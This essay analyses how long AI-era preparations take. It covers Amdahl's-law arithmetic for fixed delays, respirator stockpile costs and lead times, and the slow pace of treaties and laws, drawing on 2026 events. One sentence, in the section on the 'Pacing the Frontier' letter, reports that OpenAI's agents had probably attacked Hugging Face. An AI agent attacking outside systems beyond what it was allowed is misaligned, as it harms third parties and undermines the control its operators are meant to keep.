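In biology, Amodei guessed that such an AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, because AI could run many projects at once. But he was very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments and new equipment need several rounds, each of which takes time and builds on the last. If he is right, developing one new drug may take almost as long as developing a hundred. He admits that all of this could easily be wrong, and he runs a company that sells AI.

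### Where the waiting comes from

Biologists often wait days or weeks for cells to grow, months for results from animals, and years for results from people. In an extreme case, Amodei thinks AI-assisted medicine might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but that people might not know by then that it had worked.

A task has "serial depth" if it needs a long succession of stages, each of which must finish before the next begins. Toby Ord explained the idea with a skyscraper in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Extra builders might complete each storey sooner, but they would still have to build the ninth before the tenth. Ord thought that deep research might also need an early start for this reason. He was less certain of this than of the other factors he discussed, because he didn't know how many years ahead the work would have to begin. The examples he knew from business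 had timescales of a couple of years at most.

Cotra's example for 80,000 Hours, in which 100 AIs still have to find several insights in order, has the same structure. But order alone doesn't make a task slow. Suppose a theory needs four insights, and one AI would take 100 days on average to find each. If the search is like rolling dice until a six comes up, 100 AIs will find each insight in about a day and all four in about four days.

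If everyone must spend 20 days learning to use each insight before looking for the next, the three learning periods add 60 days. The 100 AIs would then need about 64 days, and even 10,000 AIs would need more than 60. An AI that thought 100 times as fast could do each 20 days of learning in under five hours, so long chains of pure reasoning may be a smaller obstacle than Cotra's example suggests. More chips alone wouldn't provide that speed because, as Wiblin pointed out to her, language models produce text one piece after another. The order matters much more when each insight has to pass a slow experiment before anyone can build on it.

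People can't speed up their thinking 100-fold. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration in technology to a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI could summarise a cabinet's options in seconds, but ministers would still have to understand them, argue, and find out what their voters and allies will accept. A persuasive AI might shorten this process, but ministers persuaded in an afternoon may change their minds once they have had time to think.

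Legal procedures often include deliberate waiting periods. A planning authority may give neighbours several weeks to object to a warehouse, because they need time to notice the plan and get advice. Even if AI wrote the application and all the objections within minutes, the period would still last several weeks. Unlike the time cells need to grow, this delay comes from a rule that lawmakers can change.

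### Calculate the time that remains

If AI shortens only part of a project, the rest limits the total gain. Let *s* be the share of the project's time that nobody can shorten, and *k* the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. Then:

total speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

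Suppose a large warehouse project takes 36 months today. Twelve of those months are fixed, and AI can do the other 24 months of work, including design and contracting, 100 times as fast. Here *s* is a third and *k* is 100, so the total speed-up is 1/(0.333 + 0.667/100), or about 2.9. The project still takes about 12.2 months, which is the 12 fixed months plus 24/100 of a month. If the team starts on the first day of a 12-month crunch time, the warehouse will open about a week after crunch time ends.

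| Speed-up of the other work | Time left with 12 fixed months | Time left if someone removes 6 of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 30 months |
| 2 times | 24 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 100 times | 12.2 months | 6.2 months |
| 1,000 times | 12.0 months | 6.0 months |

Increasing the speed-up from 10 times to 100 times saves about two months, while halving the fixed wait saves six. Once AI is fast, someone who can get the permit sooner may be the most useful person on the project.

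In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic about what extra thinking can do. They allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by assuming that a century of progress in a decade would take ten times as much AI research effort as it otherwise would. But they are estimating technological progress as a whole, and they point out that fast fields could raise the average even if medicine made no progress. A higher average driven by mathematics doesn't help someone who needs a particular drug or warehouse. Raising *k* from 1,000 to 10,000 would open this warehouse only about 16 hours sooner.

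The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. In real projects several steps happen at once, which can hide a delay. Suppose a supplier takes 15 months to make the warehouse's transformer, and the builders need it before their 12 months of work can start. This wait doesn't delay the project today, because it ends long before the 24 months of design and contracting do. If AI finishes the design and contracting in a week, the builders still have to wait for the transformer, and the project takes at least 27 months. A planner should therefore ask how long every step would take if all the thinking were instant, including steps that hold nothing up now.

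People can also easily mistake a speed-up in one part of the work for a speed-up of the whole. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates its productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR staff member, gave a lower personal estimate, that researchers' output had more than doubled, but some of his colleagues disagree.

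If staff did the same work as before but wrote code 8 times as fast, they would finish all their work twice as fast only if coding had taken 57% of their time, and four times as fast only if it had taken 86%. But people write more code when coding takes less time, so the formula suits a project with a fixed amount of work, such as one warehouse, better than a research laboratory.

### Work back from the date of need

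The remaining lead time is how long a project will still take after AI has sped up every step it can. The latest safe start is the date people will need the result minus the remaining lead time. If people need the warehouse on 1 January 2030 and the remaining lead time is 12.2 months, the team has to start by late December 2028. The team can wait for AI's help only if that help arrives before then.

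If AI help comes a few months too late, the team may have to start years earlier. Suppose capable AI arrives on 1 June 2029, but the team must finish design and contracting by 1 January 2029 so that the 12 fixed months of building can begin. People then have to do all 24 months of design and contracting themselves, and the latest safe start moves from December 2028 to January 2027.

The result would be different if the fixed part, such as a year of measuring how the ground settles, came first. The team could start measuring in December 2028 without AI and leave the other 24 months of work for the AI to do afterward. A team that can choose the order should usually do the fixed part first.

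Nobody knows in advance exactly when people will need the warehouse, and this uncertainty is usually a reason to start earlier. Suppose a planner estimates a 10% chance that people will need it before January 2029, a 25% chance before January 2030, and a 50% chance before January 2032. If the planner aims to have it ready in January 2032, there is a 50% chance it will be late. That risk is reasonable only if a month without a warehouse that people need is no worse than a month of keeping one they don't need yet.

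If a late month costs nine times as much as an early one, the planner should keep moving the opening date forward until the chance of being late is down to 10%. At that point, moving it one more month has a 10% chance of saving nine units of cost and a 90% chance of wasting one, so the expected saving equals the expected waste. In general, if an early month costs *E* and a late month costs *L*, the right chance of being late is *E*/(*E* + *L*).

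| Cost of a late month, compared with an early one | Right chance of being late | Ready by | Latest start with AI's help from the first day | Latest start without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | January 2032 | December 2030 | January 2029 |
| 3 times | 25% | January 2030 | December 2028 | January 2027 |
| 9 times | 10% | January 2029 | December 2027 | January 2026 |

January 2026 has already passed. A planner in the last row who can't count on AI's help should start at once and either accept a greater risk of being late or look for a smaller project. The calculation also assumes that harm grows steadily with each month of delay. If an attack would do nearly all its damage in the first week, being a month late could be as bad as being a year late. The planner would then have to compare the chance of preventing that damage with the cost of starting early.

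AI progress may also cause the threat, in which case faster progress brings forward both the arrival of AI's help and the date of need. The planner should therefore compare the remaining lead time with the gap between those two dates. Suppose the help arrives at the start of crunch time and people need the warehouse at the end. If crunch time lasts twelve months, as Cotra expects by default, the 12.2-month project will finish slightly too late whether crunch time starts in 2027 or in 2035.

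### Check whether the delay is really fixed

People often call a delay fixed because nobody has found a way around it yet. Amodei expects many limits to loosen over time, as AI helps researchers replace some animal experiments with tests on cells, or helps governments improve the rules for clinical trials. So a delay may be fixed if crunch time lasts twelve months, but not if it lasts ten years.

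Protein research shows how AI can shorten a delay. Biologists long relied on slow laboratory work to find a protein's shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold instead predicts the shape from the sequence of the protein's building blocks. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures, which in some ways matches millions of researcher-years of experiments. AlphaFold made many of those experiments unnecessary, though it didn't make them any faster. A planner who had treated the delay as fixed would have been badly wrong. Drugs still had to be tested in people, however, because a protein's shape doesn't show whether a drug is safe.

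In particle physics, the wait was much harder to avoid. Peter Higgs and other physicists predicted a new particle in 1964. Computers then improved enormously, but physicists couldn't confirm that the particle existed until 2012, after the European laboratory CERN had built a collider powerful enough to produce it. Disputes about money took up some of those 48 years, so even this delay could have been shorter. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better than today's with the data that accelerators now provide, though they might help build a bigger accelerator sooner.

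A project's history can suggest whether greater ability would shorten its delays. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but Amodei notes that they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Very little of that wait was necessary. He thinks intelligence matters most for discoveries that somebody could have made years earlier. These often come from small projects, and the same few researchers make many of them. If even the best teams have always taken about as long as everyone else over a step, the time it takes is more likely to be fixed.

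MacAskill and Moorhouse think simulations could often replace experiments in materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. They also expect AI to reuse old data and put enormous effort into choosing the most informative experiments. These methods could greatly reduce the number of rounds of experiments, but a simulated patient can't reveal a side effect that depends on biology nobody has discovered. Someone still has to test the simulation against reality, and the first few tests may take as long as experiments do now.

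Emergencies can shorten procedures. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei argues that about two months should have been enough. He adds that trials go faster when a drug works very well, because a large benefit is easier to detect. But hurried deliberation can produce worse decisions. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have made the American government's course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

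It helps to list what each of the fixed months is for. If 4 of the warehouse's 12 fixed months are for planning permission and 8 are for construction, the team could apply for permission now, using a standard design. That would cut the remaining lead time from 12.2 months to 8.2 and move the latest safe start for the rest of the work from December 2028 to April 2029. The permission might expire before anyone uses it, but applying again would be far cheaper than building a warehouse too early.

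## Start physical preparations that take years

A team with a permit to build a warehouse still needs someone to manufacture the supplies that go in it. Cotra called stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines a "prime candidate" for work to do now. Pandemic defence is a good case to examine in detail because several groups have published estimates of how many people would need protection, what the equipment costs and how long it can be stored.

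### Why the weapon could come before the defence

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the design of a biological weapon is a small amount of information, whereas a defence may consist of millions of masks and air filters. AI helps more with information than with manufacturing, at least at first. A hostile group with a mediocre AI might therefore have a weapon before a government with a better AI could protect its people.

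Defending against a virus can also cost far more than making one. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for well over $1 billion. A researcher has since made horsepox, a closely related virus, for about $100,000, less than a ten-thousandth as much.

Attackers also have to obtain DNA and do difficult laboratory work, though. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant overall help in the laboratory. But Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued in another interview with 80,000 Hours that AI is already crossing critical thresholds in biological capability.

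Laboratory robots would remove some of the difficulty for attackers, and factory robots would help defenders. Attackers would probably benefit first, because an attacker needs only one working laboratory, while defenders need tens of millions of masks.

Snyder-Beattie thinks defence is still possible. Germs can't get through walls or good filters, and heat, ultraviolet light and many chemicals destroy them. He thinks even a 10% chance that AI will speed up the creation of weapons is reason enough to hurry.

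### Which parts of the defence AI could speed up

In *The four pillars*, Snyder-Beattie argues against relying on a separate vaccine or drug for every possible threat, because a determined attacker could choose a threat that no one had prepared for. He prefers defences that work against any germ. His plan has four parts: protective equipment, clean indoor air, early detection, and medical treatments that scientists develop after identifying the threat. He thought the first three might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

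**Protective equipment.** He prefers the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. It lets in about 1% of particles. If two people wear masks that filter both inhaled and exhaled air, exposure falls by a factor of 10,000 (100 × 100), which he thinks could stop even measles from spreading.

AI could redesign the mask to use less material, find suppliers and plan deliveries. Factories would still have to make the moulds and press each mask, and people would have to wear it for a full working week to find out whether the seal holds. Snyder-Beattie admitted that he hadn't yet worn it for that long.

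**Clean indoor air.** If a disease spreads only from person to person, keeping people apart may be enough. If the germ survives in soil and dust, people will need buildings with clean air, because they have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. One option is triethylene glycol, which kills germs as a vapour and which the American gas industry already uses in large amounts. Glycol vapours can cut the germs in a closed space 10,000-fold, but Snyder-Beattie expects only about a 30-fold reduction in a real building, because moving air carries the vapour away.

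Snyder-Beattie would like a tested guidebook that lets ordinary people make a building safe within two weeks, using materials they already have or can get from a stockpile. An AI could adapt the instructions to photographs of somebody's house, but people would have to try them on real houses and measure the leaks to be sure they worked. When he gave the interview, nobody was working on this full-time, although he thought it would cost only $5–10 million a year.

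**Detection.** The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which his programme funds, looks for new viruses by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater. AI could help pick out a dangerous sequence from millions of harmless ones, but it needs a record of what is normally there. Sampling has to start in advance because wastewater from past years can't be collected later.

At the time of the interview, the project covered more than 20 American sites. Snyder-Beattie expected it would soon be able to detect a new virus before 1% of a population had caught it, and he wants to bring that down to 0.1%. If infections double every three days, they take about ten days to grow from 0.1% to 1%. Wiblin pointed out that finding a virus when it is a tenth as common takes about ten times as much sequencing. Doing ten times the sequencing would therefore detect the virus only about ten days earlier, and better analysis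 by AI wouldn't change that trade-off much unless it also reduced the sequencing needed.

**Medical treatments.** AI could save the most time here, because designing a vaccine or drug is mostly thinking. The trials and manufacturing would still take time. Under the 100 Days Mission, governments and vaccine developers aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The COVID vaccines took almost a year. Snyder-Beattie supports the mission but thinks 100 days would be too slow without other protection. He said the omicron variant of COVID infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks.

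The United States can stockpile smallpox vaccine because it knows what smallpox is, but Snyder-Beattie isn't optimistic about having the right vaccine before somebody releases an engineered disease. Against an unknown disease, spare factories and ingredients would probably be more useful than finished doses. Some COVID vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries, and even an excellent design is of little use if a single component is missing.

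### A stockpile in numbers

The United States would need between 12 and 45 million reusable respirators to give one to every worker who has to leave home to keep food, water, power and hospitals going, according to Snyder-Beattie. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 50 million essential workers. RAND's *Personal Protective Equipment Prioritization and Demand* (2026) gives a range of 5.3 million to 85.7 million, depending on which industries and risks the planner includes. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) uses an upper bound of about 45 million, which is a reasonable figure for a cautious planner.

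The Federation gives a price of $20 to $40 per respirator. At $30 each, 45 million would cost $1.35 billion. If Snyder-Beattie's team can get the price down to $10, as it hopes, they would cost $450 million. The number of workers affects the total even more than the price does. At $30 per respirator, RAND's range for the number of workers gives a total of about $160 million to $2.6 billion.

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that current testing suggests the respirators have a shelf life of 20 years, though he would like more tests. The Federation of American Scientists gives 10 years for the facepiece and 5 for the filters. If the facepieces last 10 years, the stockpile costs $135 million a year, or $3 per worker, plus a new set of filters after 5 years.

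Disposable masks cost less each, at about $1 for an N95, the standard American type, but workers need many more of them. The national stockpile held about 540 million in 2022, which would last 50 million workers less than 11 days at one a day. Reusable respirators also need only about 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of disposable masks.

The lead time is harder to estimate, because manufacturers keep their production figures confidential. Mulhall and colleagues start from American N95 sales of about $500 million a year and assume that sales of reusable respirators are between a sixth and a third of that. At $25 to $50 each, this implies that Americans buy roughly 2 to 7 million a year. The table uses 4 million a year for current output and an assumed 12 months to set up a larger output. It leaves out any respirators made during those months.

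| Yearly output for the stockpile | Time to make 45 million | Total lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million, with no expansion | More than 11 years | More than 11 years |
| 20 million | 27 months | 39 months |
| 40 million | 13.5 months | 25.5 months |
| 80 million | 7 months | 19 months |
| 160 million | 3.4 months | 15.4 months |

If a government paid in January 2027 for the capacity to make 40 million respirators a year, it would receive the last of the 45 million in February 2029. It would have 40 million by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI R&D. Waiting for crunch time would be much riskier. Even at 40 times today's estimated output, the stockpile would take more than 15 months, including 12 months of setting up. AI would have to cut the setup to about 8 months for the stockpile to be finished within a year.

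These lead times could easily be wrong, because existing factories may be able to make far more than they sell. Snyder-Beattie also notes that some overseas manufacturers claim to make these masks for less than $5. Buying from them may be the only realistic way to meet his target of 30 million by the end of 2027, about seven times estimated annual American sales. A planner should get written delivery dates from manufacturers before relying on any row of the table.

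Mulhall and colleagues estimate that private employers already have about 4.8 million respirators, and that fewer than 300,000 remain from the national stockpile's purchase in 2021. Arranging now to share the employers' respirators in an emergency would cover about a tenth of the 45 million workers without making new ones.

### What happened in 2020

The COVID pandemic tested how quickly factories could respond. In early March 2020, the American stockpile had 12 million N95 masks, about 1% of what the country was likely to need, according to Helena, an organisation that helped finance emergency supplies. The price of a mask rose from $1.20 to $12. According to a China Development Research Foundation paper on the manufacturer 3M, demand for protective equipment peaked at 20 to 40 times normal, more than the entire industry could make.

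A 3M representative told a National Academies meeting that the company already had a lot of spare capacity but still needed time to reach full production. She said regulation had helped, because an American agency had been monitoring 3M's quality plans for years, which made it easier for the company to open new production lines. Governments could therefore save time by checking potential manufacturers' quality plans before an emergency.

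AI might have prevented some of the chaos. Helena describes widespread fraud and suppliers who sold the same masks to several buyers, which a good order-tracking system could have caught. But AI would mostly have changed who got the masks, because there weren't enough for everyone.

Vaccine makers faced a longer delay because they had to develop and test a product before making billions of doses, and production was still expanding in 2021. Respirator manufacturers start with a design that works, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025) warns that supplies of disposable masks can still take months to increase.

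American factories are better prepared now. In Textile World's *AMMA* (2026), a trade association says its members can make 435 million N95s a year, or as many as 1.5 billion in an emergency. Even the emergency figure would give each of 45 million workers only one new mask every 11 days. The association wants more orders, so it has a reason to give high figures. It gave these while complaining that New York had handed out Chinese masks during a wildfire emergency in July. If customers buy elsewhere in ordinary years, some of this spare capacity may be lost before the next pandemic.

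### If AI can build the factories

In 2026 the AI industry ran short of memory chips and electric power. Even with enormous budgets and the best AI systems in the world, it couldn't build new memory factories or power lines within months.

Some of that delay was a choice. A chipmaker that expands too quickly may be left with factories it doesn't need, and quicker permits would bring some power stations into use sooner. The shortages are good evidence of how slowly physical capacity grows under today's rules and with today's AI, but weaker evidence of how fast it would grow if AI could manage construction and control robots.

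MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that such an AI could cause an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots, and production grows faster and faster. That would fit Cotra's guess that AI could control robots within a year or two of overtaking people at computer work. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she recommended an essay by Tom Davidson, of Forethought, on how much AI would have to automate. A chip factory, for example, uses machines that other machines made, in a chain that goes back to raw materials.

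Even explosive growth takes time if it starts from a small base. Suppose AI takes over the production of reusable respirators when output is 4 million a year, and output then doubles every six months. Making the first 45 million would take about two years. If output doubled every three months, it would take about 15 months, which is still longer than the crunch time that Cotra expects by default.

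But an AI-run economy could make respirators in converted factories, such as those that now make silicone kitchenware, and a frightened government might give the effort whatever resources it needed. Snyder-Beattie points out that the United States was spending about 41% of its GDP on the war effort at the end of the Second World War. With that kind of priority, building the stockpile might take only a few months.

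Cotra's two views are consistent. Robots may eventually make protective equipment quickly and cheaply, but people could need it before then. A planner who expects capable robots by 2032 should still buy masks for the years before that, but would have little reason to pay extra for a 20-year shelf life, because the robots could make replacements.

### What it costs to build too early

Canada has kept both too few pandemic supplies and too many. Before COVID, its public health agency disposed of 8.8 million masks in a change that was supposed to save about $900,000 a year in storage. In late December, the agency had about 64 million expired items left from the pandemic, and storage had cost $17 million since 2023, according to Western Standard's *Ottawa still paying millions to store expired pandemic supplies as stockpile shrinks*.

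The American mask stockpile fell short in 2020 more because it held too few masks than because they had expired. Snyder-Beattie said in his interview that the masks had been too old to wear, but he later corrected this in the transcript.

A common remedy for expiry is to rotate the stock by selling old masks to hospitals and replacing them with new ones. The Federation of American Scientists recommends this for N95s. Americans normally use about 450 million N95s a year, so a stockpile of 540 million could turn over in about 14 months if every buyer took masks from it. But a stockpile of 45 million reusable respirators would take more than 11 years to turn over at sales of 4 million a year, and their filters expire after 5 years. Rotation can't keep that stockpile fresh unless many more people start using reusable respirators at work.

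The masks may well expire before anybody needs them. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate of a 50% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID within 25 years. The Federation's estimate for future pandemics is much lower, 4% to 11% or more over 20 years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of a pandemic during the stockpile's 10-year life is about 24% on the first estimate and 2% to 6% on the second.

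A stockpile that will probably go to waste can still be a good purchase. With a 2% chance of use, spending $1.35 billion on masks is worthwhile if they would prevent more than $67.5 billion of harm in a pandemic. Preventing even a small part of the damage from another COVID would be worth more than that. The Federation's estimate is also based on history, so it doesn't include any danger that AI adds.

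The calculation is less favourable if the stockpile is for the wrong threat. Respirators work against almost any germ that people breathe in, which makes them a safer choice than a vaccine for one disease. But they may not protect people enough if a dangerous germ is everywhere in the environment, and they would be useless against an attack on the power grid. The stockpile also ties up $1.35 billion that could have been used for something else, which at 5% interest costs $67.5 million a year.

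Governments can reduce these losses by paying manufacturers for the right to buy masks quickly in an emergency. The Federation warns that the masks might arrive too late, especially if a severe pandemic disrupts deliveries. A sensible compromise is to buy a small stockpile now and pay for spare capacity to make the rest. Covering 5.3 million workers, RAND's lowest estimate, would cost about $160 million at $30 each. The first masks should go to the people who make respirators and keep the power and water running, since nobody can make the rest without these workers.

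## Start agreements, laws and public understanding that take years

A government that decides to stockpile respirators needs a budget and a manufacturer, but a treaty requires another government to want it too. People on both sides must learn about the idea and come to trust it before anyone can negotiate and ratify terms.

Cotra's example, an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI, would take years to enter "people's toolkit", as she put it to 80,000 Hours. Even if an official thinks of asking an AI to draft one, the draft will only help if the official's superiors don't dismiss it as science fiction. Wiblin suggested to her that diplomats might need to plan meetings now for a deal they could want later, and immediately added that this "sounds a bit crazy". The meetings won't happen as long as most people react that way.

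Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

AI may not speed this up much, even though it is already very persuasive in conversation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But a Chinese official who hears from an American model that China should accept inspections has a much better reason for suspicion than the people in that experiment did. The paper also points out that people may become more stubborn once anyone can generate an excellent argument for anything. It will probably be easier to explain the idea before crunch time, while people still trust each other's arguments more than they may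 later.

### Opportunities that close early

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted nearly 60 years with hardly any change. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and those could easily still be in force when AI makes it possible to mine asteroids or send probes to other stars. They suggest a rule against missions beyond the Solar System without broad international consent. Nobody may object to this rule now, because hardly any government cares about such missions yet, but a company about to profit from one certainly would.

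Governments are also setting precedents for autonomous weapons that could affect how large a drone army each country later builds. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise is loose, because an officer who approves 200 targets in ten minutes would still count as involved. But it seems to extend a similar statement that Joe Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, and later negotiators can argue about what "involved" means.

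Some opportunities end on set dates, such as elections. The House of Representatives that Americans elected in November and the current president will both be in office until January 2029. If Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI R&D is right, voters have already chosen who will govern the United States when it happens. Chief executives also tend to stay for years, and finding a replacement can take months.

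Officials can still learn about advanced AI now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect officials to keep making hugely important decisions after superintelligence arrives, if people keep control of it, and they doubt that officials will be able to learn the background once events are moving quickly. They also want governments to pay experts in AI policy and information security more, and to stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. A ministry could make both changes within a year or two, but the new staff would then need time to earn their colleagues' trust.

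### Bargains that depend on not knowing who will win

The United States and China could agree that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. The average share is the same, but if superintelligence makes the world enormously rich, a fifth of its resources could pay for nearly everything a country's people need, and the other four fifths would add much less.

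A simple model shows how much room this leaves for a deal. Suppose each country values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. The country would accept a guaranteed share as small as 4% instead of that gamble, because √0.04 is also 0.2.

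Its rival has an 80% chance of winning and would accept 64%, because √0.64 is 0.8. In general, a country with a chance *p* of winning will accept any guaranteed share above *p*². The two minimum shares, 4% and 64%, add up to 68%, which leaves 32% to bargain over.

| Stronger country's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Smallest share the weaker country would accept | Left to bargain over |
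|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Countries have to make a deal early, because a deal becomes harder to reach as the likely winner becomes clearer, and impossible once one country has won.

The table assumes both countries agree about the odds. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand 64%, and no split will satisfy both. In this model, a deal is impossible if both put their chances above about 71%. The square root is also only an assumption, and a leader who wants to dominate the world more than to enrich his country might refuse any share below 100%.

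Enforcement is harder still. A country that has won already controls everything, so it would give up 20% and gain very little by keeping its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible, though they hope AI could help. A promise is easier to believe if the country receiving it already holds something valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like to see data centres and important parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. This would also give those countries some means of enforcing agreements with each other, but the United States and China have no comparable arrangement.

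The same reasoning applies within a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Strict limits will be much harder to pass once particular people can see that AI is about to give them that power.

### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the law's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, until August 2026.

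| Stage of the EU AI Act | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 7 years 3 months |

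An AI could have drafted the whole law in a day, but that would have saved very little of this time, because member states and the European Parliament had to agree on it, companies had to prepare, and experts had to write technical standards. The standards were late, which was one reason for the postponement. So planners can't treat a law's dates as certain even after it has passed.

Illinois has a shorter delay. Its AI law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026, but the audits it requires don't begin until 2028, at least 17 months later. A twelve-month crunch time that started the day the governor signed would end before the first audit.

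Legislatures can move much faster when they want to. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, American lawmakers were negotiating at the end of November to add three bills on exports of chips and other advanced technology to defence legislation that had to pass by year-end. Bills like these can be added quickly because they already have sponsors who have spent months defending them. AI can write a new bill in minutes, but the bill would still need sponsors.

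### Did the idea need years?

Cotra gave her estimate in October 2025, so 2026 was an early test of it.

Others had proposed similar ideas before her. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies, called for a six-month pause in the largest AI experiments. In autumn 2025, it published a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, which more than 50,000 people signed, according to AI Safety Newsletter. But few heads of AI companies had publicly supported such proposals.

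This changed on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Within a day, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The number of signatures later passed 1,290.

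Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for tools that governments could use if a slowdown ever became necessary. It was not yet a call to slow down, and Reece (2026) quotes a passage about "the option to buy time". Even so, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that a campaign once led by sceptics and academics now had the support of company founders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

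A week before the letter, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident may have persuaded some people to sign, but the organisers had probably started work on the letter earlier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse had proposed something stronger than the letter in 2025, a "union of concerned computer scientists" whose members would refuse to work for companies that crossed certain lines. The people who signed the letter made a request without threatening to leave, so they have not yet used the influence that comes from being able to refuse work. AI researchers will lose most of that influence when AI can do their jobs.

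In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI enough for safety work to keep up. Two days later, the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute, assessed the proposal in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Before the end of the month, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Americans called the dialogue a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

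Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the difference may mean little. But a treaty that limited superintelligence would have to define it. In November, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but hadn't gone into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Six technology companies also signed an accord at the White House in September, promising internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

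Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing models and keep human judgement in control. On 16 November, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Three days later, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. If the two presidents did agree on "minimum guardrails" that day, as BigGo Finance says, they did not turn them into a treaty.

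Progress takes months even on subjects easier than AI. The United States and China decided to create a Board of Trade after their summit in May, but it didn't meet until 13 November, and then by video. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, consultant George Chen says agricultural trade is relatively straightforward compared with AI and chips. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, which is a good reason to put an agreement in writing before one of them leaves office.

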